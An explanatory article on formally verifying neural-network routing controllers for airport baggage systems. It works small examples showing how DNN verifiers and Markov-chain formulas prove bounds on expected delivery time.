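# Formal verification of learned controllers against performance measures such as expected delivery time

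## What does it mean to verify a learned controller's performance?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers, whereas testing checks only the cases somebody tried. Engineers first applied it to hardware and ordinary software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, including those that act as controllers. A controller, or policy, is a rule for choosing the next action based on observations. Most proofs about learned controllers concern individual decisions, but the people who run the controlled system usually care more about its performance over many decisions, which is harder to verify.

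Airport baggage handling illustrates the difference. At each diverter, a junction in the conveyor system, the controller sends a bag one of two ways. Suppose the controller is a neural network that outputs a probability for each way, and the system chooses at random using those probabilities. With existing tools, an engineer can prove that small changes to the network's input never push the probability of the correct turn below one half. That proof is useful, but the airport's operators want to know the expected delivery time, which is the average time from a bag's entry to its arrival at its destination, taken over the controller's random choices. A bag may pass many diverters, and a proof about one of them gives little information about that average.

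### A network small enough to work by hand

A feed-forward neural network is a stack of layers. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) define a layer as a matrix of weights, a vector of biases and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the weights, adds the biases and applies the function to the result. In a ReLU network, each layer's activation function is either the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), or the identity, usually in the last layer. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, and this change in behaviour at zero causes nearly all the difficulty in verifying these networks.

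Here is a network with two inputs x and y, two ReLUs and two outputs:

g = ReLU(x − y),  h = ReLU(x + y − 1),  L = h,  R = 2g

L and R are the logits, the network's raw scores for left and right. (A real baggage controller has far more of everything, and its inputs include node embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent conveyor locations.) The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to each score and divides by the sum. So the routing probability, the chance that the diverter sends the bag left, is

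p = e^L / (e^L + e^R) = 1 / (1 + e^(R − L))

At x = 1 and y = 1, the first ReLU receives 0 and the second receives 1, so L = 1, R = 0, and p is about 0.73.

With only two outputs, p depends only on the difference between the logits, L − R. The condition p ≥ 0.5 is the same as L − R ≥ 0, and p ≥ 0.6 is the same as L − R ≥ ln 1.5, roughly 0.405. The exponentials drop out, leaving a linear condition on the logits, the kind verifiers handle best.

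### One query, answered

Suppose the inputs may be slightly off. A perturbation set is the set of inputs for which a property must hold, usually those close to a nominal input. If x and y can each range from 0.8 to 1.2, we must check whether the diverter still favours left for every combination of their values.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the general problem as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, where every input that meets the precondition must lead to an output that meets the postcondition. In practice, the tools look for a violation by answering an output reachability query, which means determining whether any input in a given set makes the network's output fall in a given region. The region holds the bad outputs, so a "no" proves that the postcondition holds for every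 input in the set, and a "yes" comes with a counterexample. For the small network, the bad region is L − R ≤ 0.

The crudest approach is to push intervals through the layers. Over the box, x − y lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so g lies between 0 and 0.4 and R between 0 and 0.8. Meanwhile x + y − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does L. The difference L − R is therefore at least 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which doesn't determine whether it is always positive. The bound is loose because the minimum of L and the maximum of R never occur together. L is smallest when x and y are both 0.8, where R is zero.

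Splitting into cases avoids this. The second ReLU receives only positive inputs in the box, so it acts as the identity and needs no split. The first ReLU's input can be positive or negative. If x ≤ y, it outputs zero, and L − R = x + y − 1, which is at least 0.6. If x ≥ y, it passes its input through, and L − R = (x + y − 1) − 2(x − y) = 3y − x − 1. The smallest value of that in the box is 0.2, at x = 1.2 and y = 0.8. L − R is positive in both cases, so the property holds. The calculation also gives the exact worst case, p ≈ 0.55. A stricter property requiring p to be at least 0.6 would therefore fail, with (1.2, 0.8) as a counterexample.

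### How verifiers scale this up

Each case above was an ordinary linear problem, which computers solve easily, but a network can have too many cases to solve one by one. As Swisa and Katz note in *Learning to Split* (2025), a network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N on/off patterns. Each network in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that most of the field has used, has 300 neurons and so could have roughly 10^90 patterns. A usable verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

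*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that verifies networks by constraint solving. Marabou represents the network and the bad output region as one set of linear and piecewise-linear constraints, then searches for values that satisfy them all. At each stage of the search, it first tightens the bounds on every neuron, which often shows that a ReLU can only be on or only be off. It then looks for an assignment by minimising the total amount by which the current values violate the ReLU constraints. If the total violation reaches zero, the values are a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total violation and continues in both branches. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property is true, and Marabou can write a certificate for a separate program to check.

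The order of the splits matters a lot. Swisa and Katz show this on a toy network with two ReLUs. If the verifier splits on one of them first, bound tightening alone rules out the whole "off" half, whereas starting with the other means visiting all four patterns.

The other family of tools computes bounds first and splits the problem into cases only when the bounds are inconclusive. The main trick is to replace the ReLU's kink with straight lines. Between −0.4 and 0.4, ReLU(t) never rises above the line 0.5t + 0.2. Substituting that line for g in the small network gives L − R ≥ (x + y − 1) − (x − y) − 0.4 = 2y − 1.4, which is at least 0.2 on the box. This takes one pass with no splitting, and here the bound happens to be exact. In a deep network, the slack accumulates from layer to layer, and the final bound is often too loose to be conclusive. The verifier then splits the problem, either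 on a ReLU or by cutting the input box into pieces, and recomputes the bounds.

α,β-CROWN is the best-known tool of this kind. It tunes the slopes of the straight lines (the α) by gradient descent. The β are multipliers that carry the split constraints into the bound calculation, so that a split on a neuron actually tightens the result. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), this spares the tool from solving a linear program at every leaf of the search, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once. The two families are closer than they look: *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats both as versions of branch and bound.

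### Sound, complete, and slow in the worst case

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) uses the terms in much this way. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. For example, the bound of −0.2 above was correct but did not decide the question. Adding exhaustive branching makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

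Verifying a ReLU network may take a very long time because the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Translating 3-SAT into a network shows why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds, provided the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To enforce that condition, the network also computes a term for each variable. For a, the term is ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network then adds up the clause outputs and, separately, the variable terms. Some input brings both totals to zero exactly when the formula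 has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original NP-completeness proof and showed that the hardness remains with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving such a network's output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard (coNP is the counterpart of NP for "every input" questions) over any fixed set of inputs that contains an open region. Restricting the inputs to a small perturbation set therefore doesn't remove the hardness in the worst case, though it tends to help in practice because fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

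### Which tools lead

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the clearest picture of how neural network verifiers compare. α,β-CROWN won it every year from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*) and again in July 2026, when it scored 2,344 points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Vibecheck, a newcomer that a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points. PyRAT came third, as it had in 2025, and NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

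Marabou entered neither of those two editions, but in 2023 it came second overall and first among tools that run without a graphics processor. The ranking also doesn't show which instances each tool solves. König compared eight complete verifiers, most of them from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, and found that each of the top ones solved instances that others missed.

The competition also tests soundness in practice, since a program can have bugs even when its algorithm is sound. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Arithmetic is part of the difficulty. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, a proof may treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the network in use rounds every step to floating-point precision. A property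 that holds by a very small margin in the proof can therefore fail in the network in use.

### One decision or a whole run

Every query so far concerns a single evaluation of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls such properties step-wise and distinguishes them from multi-step properties, which concern whole trajectories of the controller and its environment. In the survey's example of a robot that steers by lidar, "with an obstacle straight ahead, never choose forward" is a step-wise property, while "from these starting positions, never collide" is a multi-step property, and checking it requires a model of how the robot moves.

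Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate a safety requirement over a long run, because small errors compound. Their table lists both Marabou and α,β-CROWN as tools for step-wise verification. For multi-step verification, they find no standard benchmarks, and the computation required grows quickly with the length of the run.

Expected delivery time is a multi-step property, but it doesn't quite fit the survey's basic multi-step question, which is whether any trajectory reaches an unsafe state. One unsafe trajectory is enough to refute a safety claim, but no single run can refute a claim about an average. For example, a bag can circle the hall for an hour and the mean delivery time can still be six minutes, if this happens rarely enough. The most closely related methods in the survey bound the probability that a run satisfies some requirement,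 since that probability also depends on all the runs together.

Expected delivery time also depends on several of the network's outputs together, so no single output region can capture it. Suppose a bag meets two diverters in turn. If both send it left, it arrives in 2 minutes; otherwise it takes 10. If the diverters send it left with probabilities p and q, the average is 10 − 8pq minutes, so an average of 6 or less requires pq ≥ 0.5. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 meet the target, at 5.8 minutes. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 miss it, at 6.1, even though both are higher than 0.55. Whether 0.7 is good enough at one diverter therefore depends on what the network outputs at the other, for a different input. An engineer could require at least 0.71 at both diverters and check each with a step-wise query. That would be sound, but it would also reject 0.55 and 0.95, the faster of the two pairs.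 Accepting that pair requires analyzing both evaluations of the network together, using the formula that combines them.

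## How does expected delivery time follow from the network's output probabilities?

A bag's average delivery time depends on the layout of the conveyors, the travel time on each belt and the probability of each turn. The airport's plans supply the layout and the belt times, and the neural network supplies the probabilities. Linear algebra is enough to combine them into one formula, but only if the controller's input leaves out most of what is happening around the bag.

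### From a table of estimates to a neural network

The controller descends from a method for routing data packets. In 1993 Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, proposed Q-routing, in which every node of a communication network learns for itself where to forward packets. Node x keeps a table of numbers Qₓ(d, y), each an estimate of how long a packet bound for d will take if x passes it to its neighbour y. The node picks the neighbour with the lowest estimate, and that neighbour immediately returns its own best estimate, t, of the time remaining. If the packet waited w seconds in x's queue and spent s seconds in transit, then w + s + t is a fresher estimate than the one in the table, so x corrects the entry:

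new Qₓ(d, y) = old Qₓ(d, y) + η · (w + s + t − old Qₓ(d, y))

The learning rate η was usually 0.5, which moves the entry halfway to the new value. Boyan and Littman describe Q-routing as a version of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm that runs while the network is in use and measures delivery time instead of counting hops. On an irregular grid of 36 nodes, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing in light traffic. In heavy traffic, shortest-path routing overloaded two nodes in the middle of the grid, while Q-routing learned to send some packets on longer routes around them. Boyan and Littman also tried replacing the table with a neural network, which could use queue lengths and the time of day as inputs, but the results were inconclusive.

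The idea worked much better a quarter of a century later, when Mukhutdinov, Filchenkov and colleagues (2019) applied it to baggage as well as packets in *Multi-agent deep learning for simultaneous optimization for time and energy*. Their method, DQN-Routing, gives the neural network the current node, the destination and the available neighbours, each in one-hot code (a one for each node included and zeros elsewhere). The network also receives the adjacency matrix, which shows which nodes are connected. It has one output for every node in the graph, and the program excludes nodes that aren't neighbours by adding a very large negative number, such as −1,000,000, to their outputs. Each neighbour's output is a score equal to minus the estimated cost of the rest of the journey through that neighbour. The softmax function turns the scores into routing probabilities, which the router uses to pick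 a neighbour at random.

Random choice was a deliberate change from Q-routing. In a simulated computer network, Mukhutdinov and colleagues found that routers which always took the best-scoring neighbour had difficulty returning to good routes after a traffic peak. Randomness also suits verification, because softmax probabilities and the average delivery time change gradually as the scores change. A controller that always takes the best score switches routes abruptly when two scores cross.

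The neural network first learns to imitate a shortest-path algorithm, because networks that started from random weights learned slowly and ended up with poor routes. For the computer-network tests, this stage used about 230,000 of the algorithm's actions. The network then learns by reinforcement. After each hop, the neighbour returns its best score, and the sender adjusts its weights to move its own score towards the neighbour's score minus a penalty for the hop. For baggage, the penalty is the time spent on the conveyor section plus a weighted term for the extra energy the conveyor uses because of the bag.

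Mukhutdinov and colleagues tested DQN-Routing on a simulated system of 14 conveyors, divided into 27 sections, with two entrances and four exits. When the flow of bags to the exits was uneven, the average bag took 42.0 seconds with DQN-Routing and 38.0 seconds with shortest-path routing, but DQN-Routing used about 9% less energy. These times are averages over simulated runs, so they don't guarantee a bound on expected delivery time.

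### Vectors in place of node numbers

One-hot codes and an adjacency matrix make the input grow with the conveyor system, and a one-hot code doesn't indicate where a node is. A later version, DQN-LE, replaces both with node embeddings. In *Joint learning of agents and graph embeddings in a conveyor belt control problem* (2022), Rybkin, Filchenkov and colleagues credit DQN-LE to Mukhutdinov's 2019 master's thesis.

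LE stands for Laplacian eigenmaps, a method of giving connected nodes similar vectors. It chooses vectors y₁, y₂, … to minimise the sum of wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² over all links, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j. A normalising condition prevents every node from getting the same vector. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the individual link weights elsewhere. For three nodes in a row, the first useful eigenvector is (1, 0, −1), so a single coordinate is enough to put the nodes in the right order. The system recomputes the vectors when a belt breaks down or returns to service.

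*Multi-agent adaptive routing by multi-head-attention-based twin agents using reinforcement learning* (Gribanov, Filchenkov and colleagues, 2022) describes two other differences between DQN-LE and its predecessor. DQN-LE replaces the smooth tanh activation function with ReLU, which suits verifiers such as Marabou. It also scores one neighbour at a time, taking the embeddings of the current node, the destination and that neighbour as input and returning a single score. At a diverter, the program therefore runs the same network twice, once for each exit, and applies softmax to the two scores.

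### The conveyor system as a graph

*DQNroute*, the open-source simulator that implements these controllers, represents a baggage system as a directed graph. The edges are stretches of conveyor. The nodes are the diverters, sources where bags enter, junctions where one conveyor ends and passes its bags to another, and sinks where bags leave.

Each node has at most two incoming and two outgoing edges. Only junctions have two incoming edges, and only diverters have two outgoing edges. Each bag's sink stays the same throughout its trip.

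The controller chooses where to send a bag only at diverters. Everywhere else the bag has only one way to go, so an analyst can merge each stretch from one diverter to the next into a single edge whose travel time is the sum of the travel times along that stretch. For a given sink, a system with hundreds of nodes and 20 diverters reduces to 20 unknown probabilities and a list of fixed times.

### What makes the journey a Markov chain

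A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probabilities for the next move depend only on the current state. In an absorbing Markov chain, there is also at least one state that the process never leaves, and the process can reach such a state from any other. The bag's journey is an absorbing Markov chain only under some assumptions, with the bag's possible locations as the states and its sink as the absorbing state.

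DQN-Routing normally keeps learning while it runs, so the same diverter could send a bag left with probability 0.8 on one pass and 0.7 on the next. *DQNroute* computes expected delivery time assuming that the network is "frozen" during the delivery. Its weights stay fixed, so each diverter has one probability per destination.

The controller must also base its decision on the bag's location and destination alone. The feed-forward network of DQN-LE can meet this condition, but several of its relatives can't. In their baggage tests, Mukhutdinov and colleagues gave each router an extra input saying whether the neighbouring conveyors were running or idle, and that depends on other bags. They also tried recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next. In one of these designs the memory travels with the bag, so two bags at the same diverter with the same destination can have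 different chances of turning left because they came by different routes. (Little is lost by leaving the recurrent designs out, at least on this evidence: both were slightly slower than the plain network in the uneven-traffic test, at 42.9 seconds, and both used more energy.)

Finally, the calculation requires known travel times. For example, a bag takes 10 seconds to cross a 10-metre section moving at 1 metre per second. The time may vary at random, since only its mean enters the calculation, but that mean can't depend on how many other bags are present.

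That last assumption removes congestion, which Q-routing was mainly invented to handle. Mukhutdinov and colleagues point out that with constant, known costs the routing problem reduces to finding shortest paths, which doesn't require a neural network. The resulting formula therefore describes a single bag in a system without congestion. It is still useful because an airport might adopt a learned controller for its energy savings or its behaviour in changing traffic, and would want to know how much time it wastes under ordinary conditions, where the best possible answer is easy to compute. A later section covers what happens when an assumption fails outright.

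Delivery time is also convenient because a bag's total is the sum of its times on the separate edges, as Zhurba, Filchenkov and colleagues (2022) note in *Continuous control algorithms for conveyer belt routing based on multi-agent deep reinforcement learning*. Energy can't be divided this way, because a conveyor uses power to move its belt, which may carry several bags. Two bags sent together over a long stretch can use less energy than the same bags sent separately over short ones. An exact formula for expected energy would therefore need to track all the bags at once.

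### One equation per diverter

Fix a destination, and write T(v) for the expected time from node v to that destination. At the destination itself T is zero. Anywhere else, the bag takes one of the exits, spends some time on the belt, and then faces the expected time from wherever it has arrived. Averaging over the exits gives

T(v) = Σᵤ P(v, u) · [τ(v, u) + T(u)]

where P(v, u) is the probability of moving from v to u and τ(v, u) is the belt time. The Markov property does its work in the term T(u). Without it, the expected remaining time at u would also depend on how the bag got there, and the equation would need a separate unknown for every possible history.

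Here is the smallest example with a loop in it. Diverter A sends a bag to the sink with probability p, which takes 10 seconds, and otherwise to diverter B, which takes 5. Diverter B sends the bag to the sink with probability q, which takes 20 seconds, and otherwise back to A, which takes 5. The equations are

T(A) = 10p + (1 − p)(5 + T(B))

T(B) = 20q + (1 − q)(5 + T(A))

Substituting the second into the first puts T(A) on both sides, with a factor of (1 − p)(1 − q) on the right. That factor is the probability that a bag at A goes round the loop and returns. Collecting terms, and writing T for T(A), gives

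T = (10 + 15q(1 − p)) / (p + q − pq)

With p = q = 0.9 the average delivery time is 11.5 seconds, and with p = q = 0.5 it is 18.3 seconds. In the second case, a bag makes an average of 1/3 trips round the 10-second loop, which adds 3.3 seconds. The other 15 seconds are the average time for the final exit, since two thirds of bags leave directly from A in 10 seconds and one third leave through B in 25.

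The effect of q is less obvious. The table gives T in seconds:

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 22.6 |
| p = 0.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| p = 2/3 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 11.5 |

Raising p always shortens the average delivery time. Raising q, so that B sends more bags straight to the sink, shortens it when p is below 2/3 and lengthens it when p is above 2/3. From B, a bag takes 20 seconds to reach the sink directly, or 5 seconds to return to A plus the expected time from there, T(A). Returning to A is therefore faster on average exactly when T(A) is under 15 seconds, and T(A) equals 15 seconds when p is 2/3, for any q.

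An engineer who looked only at B might well require it to send bags to the sink with probability at least 0.9, since the bags are supposed to end up there. If A works well, that requirement slows deliveries, and the engineer couldn't tell this from B's inputs and outputs alone.

### Why the scores don't already give the answer

DQN-Routing's scores estimate the remaining cost. Even if that cost is purely time, the scores aren't a reliable substitute for the equations, because a score can be wrong, and even a perfect one may measure something other than the expected delivery time we want.

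Suppose training has worked perfectly. The sender's target uses the neighbour's *best* score, so the scores describe the fastest possible continuation. At A they are −10 for the direct exit and −20 for the exit to B. At B they are −20 for the sink and −15 for going back. If the system divides scores by 10 before applying softmax, a common way to keep more randomness in the choices, then p is 0.73, q is 0.38 and T is 13.8 seconds. The network's best score at A still corresponds to 10 seconds, because it is the score for always making the best choice from then on, and the controller sometimes makes a slower one.

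Gribanov and colleagues say that DQN-Routing's training target is an average over the possible next moves, whereas the 2019 paper gives a maximum. With an average weighted by the controller's own probabilities, perfectly trained scores would match the true expected times. But real training isn't perfect, so a proof can't rely on the scores being accurate. A calculation based on the routing probabilities still gives the controller's actual performance, because the diverters use those same probabilities even when the network estimates the remaining time badly.

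### The matrix form, and when it has an answer

For more than a few diverters it is easier to write all the equations at once. List every location except the sink. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between these locations, and let c be the column of average times for the next move from each. (This Q has nothing to do with the Q in Q-routing.) If t is the column of expected delivery times, then

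t = c + Qt, so (I − Q)t = c, and t = (I − Q)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix. In the two-diverter example,

Q = [ 0, 1 − p ; 1 − q, 0 ] and c = [ 5 + 5p ; 5 + 15q ]

with semicolons separating the rows. The inverse has a concrete meaning, because (I − Q)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … whenever that sum converges. An entry of Qᵏ is the probability that a bag starting at one location is at another after k moves. Adding these up over all k gives the expected number of visits. With p = q = 0.5, a bag that starts at A visits A 1.33 times on average and B 0.67 times. The average next move takes 7.5 seconds from A and 12.5 from B, and 1.33 × 7.5 + 0.67 × 12.5 comes to 18.3 seconds again.

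The same algebra can also be used to calculate the probability that a packet is delivered. *Taking Probabilistic NetKAT to the Limit* describes a programming language for packet networks and a tool that translates its programs into absorbing Markov chains. The tool solves these chains exactly with a linear algebra package, without sampling. In the paper's opening example, three switches connect a source to a destination over links that each fail 20% of the time. A packet has an 80% chance of arriving under a simple routing scheme and a 96% chance under one that can detour around a failed link.

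The inverse exists exactly when a bag can reach the sink from every location in the list by moves of positive probability. If it can, there are a number of moves n and a probability ε > 0 such that a bag at any of these locations arrives within n moves with probability at least ε. The probability that it is still travelling after kn moves is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks fast enough for the infinite sum to converge. If some location has no such route, some group of locations traps bags forever. Each row of Q for that group sums to 1 within the group, so the group's block of I − Q maps a column of ones to zero, and I − Q has no inverse. In the example this happens only at p = q = 0, where the bag circles between A and B forever.

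Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero for finite scores. If every location has a conveyor path to the sink, each step of that path therefore has positive probability, and the expected delivery time is finite. It can still be very long, such as about 510 seconds in the example when p = q = 0.01.

But the same property causes trouble in a system with several sinks. After a certain turn at a diverter, a bag bound for exit W may be able to reach only exit X. If softmax gives that turn even a one-in-a-million chance, some bags never arrive, and the expected time to W is infinite. The remedy is to forbid, for each destination, any turn from which bags can't reach it. The forbidden branches drop out of the chain for that destination, and a diverter with only one permitted branch no longer involves a choice. DQN-Routing does something similar when it adds −1,000,000 to the scores of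 nodes that aren't neighbours.

### Averaging over sources and destinations

An airport has many entrances and exits, so "the" expected delivery time is an average of averages:

T̄ = Σ w(s, d) · T(s, d)

T(s, d) is the expected time from source s to sink d, and w(s, d) is the share of bags that make that trip. Without traffic data, every pair can have the same weight.

The destination is part of the network's input, so the same diverter can have different routing probabilities for different sinks, and each sink needs its own Markov chain. Sources don't need separate chains, because solving the equations for one sink gives the expected time from every location. For the simulated system with two entrances and four exits, the average covers up to eight source-sink pairs but requires only four chains. In the two-diverter example with p = q = 0.5, the expected time is 18.3 seconds for bags entering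 at A and 21.7 seconds for bags entering at B. If half the bags enter at each, the overall mean is 20.0 seconds.

Such a mean can be low even when one route is slow. If one pair carries 1% of the bags and takes ten minutes while all the others take one minute, the mean is about 65 seconds. Operators who care about the slow route can put a limit on T(s, d) for that pair, using the same equations.

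One neural network computes all these probabilities. With 20 diverters and four sinks, there may be up to 80 of them, each requiring two runs of the network. Mean delivery time therefore depends on multiple runs, as Buzhinsky and Shalyto (2022) stress in *Towards neural routing with verified bounds on performance*.

### T as a ratio of polynomials

For fixed weights and a fixed input, the probabilities are numbers, and a computer can solve the linear equations almost instantly. But verification must cover a whole perturbation set, over which the probabilities vary, so it helps to treat p and q as variables and derive T as a function of them. A Markov chain whose transition probabilities contain variables is called a parametric Markov chain.

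The expected delivery time T is always a ratio of polynomials in the routing probabilities. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, expresses each unknown as one determinant divided by another, and a determinant is a sum of products of matrix entries. The entries here are constants, routing probabilities and one minus routing probabilities. The denominator is the determinant of I − Q, which in the example is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq. If the conveyors contain no loops, an analyst can order the locations so that bags only move forward, which makes the determinant 1. T is then a polynomial, like the 10 − 8pq minutes for two diverters in turn.

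For one destination, each routing probability appears in only one row of the equations, because it belongs to one diverter. A determinant is linear in each of its rows, so if every probability except p stays fixed, T has the form (a + bp)/(c + dp). Where the denominator stays positive, T either never falls or never rises as p grows. The direction depends on the other probabilities, as the example showed for q. If the probabilities can vary independently over a range, the worst case is therefore always at a corner, with every probability at one end of its range.

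Parametric model checking automates this calculation. An ordinary probabilistic model checker takes a Markov chain with numerical probabilities and computes a quantity such as an expected time. A parametric model checker accepts letters in place of these numbers and returns a formula. Tools such as PRISM and Storm can do this. A standard technique is state elimination, which removes the locations one by one and replaces each with direct connections between its neighbours.

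Removing B from the example leaves three ways for a bag at A to proceed:

- to the sink directly, with probability p, in 10 seconds
- to the sink through B, with probability (1 − p)q, in 25 seconds
- back to A through B, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), in 10 seconds

The average time for one such move is 10p + 25(1 − p)q + 10(1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to 10 + 15q(1 − p). The bag repeats the move until it reaches the sink, so on average it makes 1 / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) moves. Multiplying the average time per move by the average number of moves gives the earlier formula for T.

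The formulas can become very large when there are many diverters. A polynomial that is linear in each of n variables can have up to 2ⁿ terms, which is about a million for 20 diverters. The actual number depends on the layout and on the order in which the tool removes locations. Removing a location with many connections early takes more computation, because every way in has to be joined to every way out. This is less of a problem in conveyor graphs, where each node starts with at most two edges in or out, though the shortcuts that elimination adds can raise those numbers.

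The formula lets p and q vary independently between 0 and 1, but in the real controller both depend on the same weights, and changing the embedding of one location can change several probabilities at once. The example misses a 15-second target at p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, but that matters only if some permitted input makes the network output that pair. The DNN verifier determines whether such an input exists.

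## How can a DNN verifier prove a bound on expected delivery time?

A DNN verifier answers output reachability queries for deep neural networks, so it can only check properties of a network's outputs. Expected delivery time comes from a formula that combines many runs of the network, so a verifier can't bound it directly. For DQN-Routing, Buzhinsky and Shalyto reduce the claim that mean delivery time never exceeds a given bound, under several assumptions, to a number of output reachability queries, which existing tools can answer. They describe the method as sound and complete. *DQNroute* includes an implementation that uses Marabou.

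The mathematics behind a reduction of this kind is short, and the two-diverter example is enough to show most of it.

### Which inputs the bound has to cover

Once the weights are frozen, only the node embeddings in DQN-LE's input can still vary, and *DQNroute* checks robustness to changes in them. A natural perturbation set lets every coordinate of every embedding differ from its nominal value by at most a small ε. This set is a box, which a verifier can take as a list of linear constraints.

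Treat diverter A, diverter B and the sink S as the only nodes in the example. The controller then runs its network four times, once for each exit of each diverter:

| Exit | Current node | Destination | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to sink | A | S | S |
| A to B | A | S | B |
| B to sink | B | S | S |
| B to A | B | S | A |

A's embedding appears in three of the four runs, so an error in that one vector can change both p, the probability that A sends a bag straight to the sink, and q, the probability that B does. Any method that treats p and q as unrelated ignores this shared dependence.

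A small ε also doesn't cover every change to an embedding. The coordinates come from eigenvectors, and an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so a program that recomputes the embeddings after a belt failure could return nearly the same vectors with some signs flipped. A flipped sign changes any coordinate far from zero by much more than ε. The engineer has to fix the signs by some convention or repeat the verification on the new vectors.

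### Turning a probability into a linear condition

Write z₁ and z₂ for a diverter's two scores. As in the small network worked by hand earlier, a limit on the probability is a linear condition on the scores. The first exit's probability is at least c exactly when

z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln(c/(1 − c))

So p ≥ 0.6 requires a score difference of at least 0.405, and q ≥ 0.2 requires a difference of at least −1.386. If the system divides the scores by 10 before applying softmax, both thresholds are multiplied by 10. DQN-Routing's scores are minus the estimated remaining cost, so when that cost is purely time, p ≥ 0.6 with this scaling means the network must estimate that the direct exit is at least 4.05 seconds faster.

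The logarithms are irrational, so the engineer has to round them in the direction that makes the requirement stricter. To prove p ≥ 0.6, the engineer requires a difference of at least 0.4055 rather than 0.405.

There is a practical snag. The two scores come from separate runs of the network, while a verifier expects one network with one input. The usual fix is to build a larger network out of copies. If a layer of the original has weight matrix W, the corresponding layer of the doubled network has

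[ W, 0 ; 0, W ]

so the two copies run side by side without affecting each other. The first layer is slightly different, because both copies read the same embeddings of the current node and the destination, and each reads its own neighbour's. A final layer subtracts one score from the other. The result is an ordinary ReLU network with a single output, D = z₁ − z₂, and twice as many ReLUs as the original.

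Marabou can now determine whether any permitted perturbation can push p down to 0.6 by checking whether D at diverter A can be 0.4055 or less for any embeddings in the box.

### From ranges to the slowest corner

A reachability query returns yes or no, so finding the range of a probability p takes several queries. The engineer might first ask whether p can be 0.5 or less. A "no" proves that p is always above 0.5, and the engineer can then ask whether it can be 0.75 or less. Each query halves the interval, so seven locate the minimum to within 0.01. A "yes" doesn't prove a lower bound, but it comes with a specific input at which p may be well below the threshold, which can shorten the search.

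Suppose these queries show that p stays between 0.6 and 0.9, and q between 0.2 and 0.9. The pairs (p, q) that the controller can actually produce form some unknown shape inside this rectangle. The rectangle itself is easy to handle, because the largest value of T, the expected delivery time for a bag entering at A, is always at one of its corners. Checking the four corners is therefore enough:

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.9 |
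|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 16.47 s | 16.04 s |
| p = 0.9 | 11.20 s | 11.46 s |

No permitted perturbation can raise the average above 16.47 seconds, so the controller provably meets a target of 17.

That proof uses more queries than it needs, because a single query establishing the lower limit on p at diverter A proves the target whatever B does. The upper limits of 0.9 are unnecessary, since T always falls as p rises, and at p = 0.6 it also falls as q rises. The lower limit on q is unnecessary too. If q were zero, B would send every bag back to A, and T would be 10/p, or 16.67 seconds at p = 0.6, which is still under 17. It is therefore worth looking at the formula for T before running the verifier, because the formula shows which probabilities matter for a given target and how tightly each needs bounding.

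Twenty diverters have about a million corners for each destination. Each corner requires solving only a small set of linear equations, so checking them all is feasible with 20 diverters, but not with 60. Policy iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes, finds the worst corner without checking them all. The engineer picks any corner and solves for the expected times. The engineer then switches every diverter where the slower exit doesn't already have as much probability as its range allows, solves again, and repeats until nothing changes.

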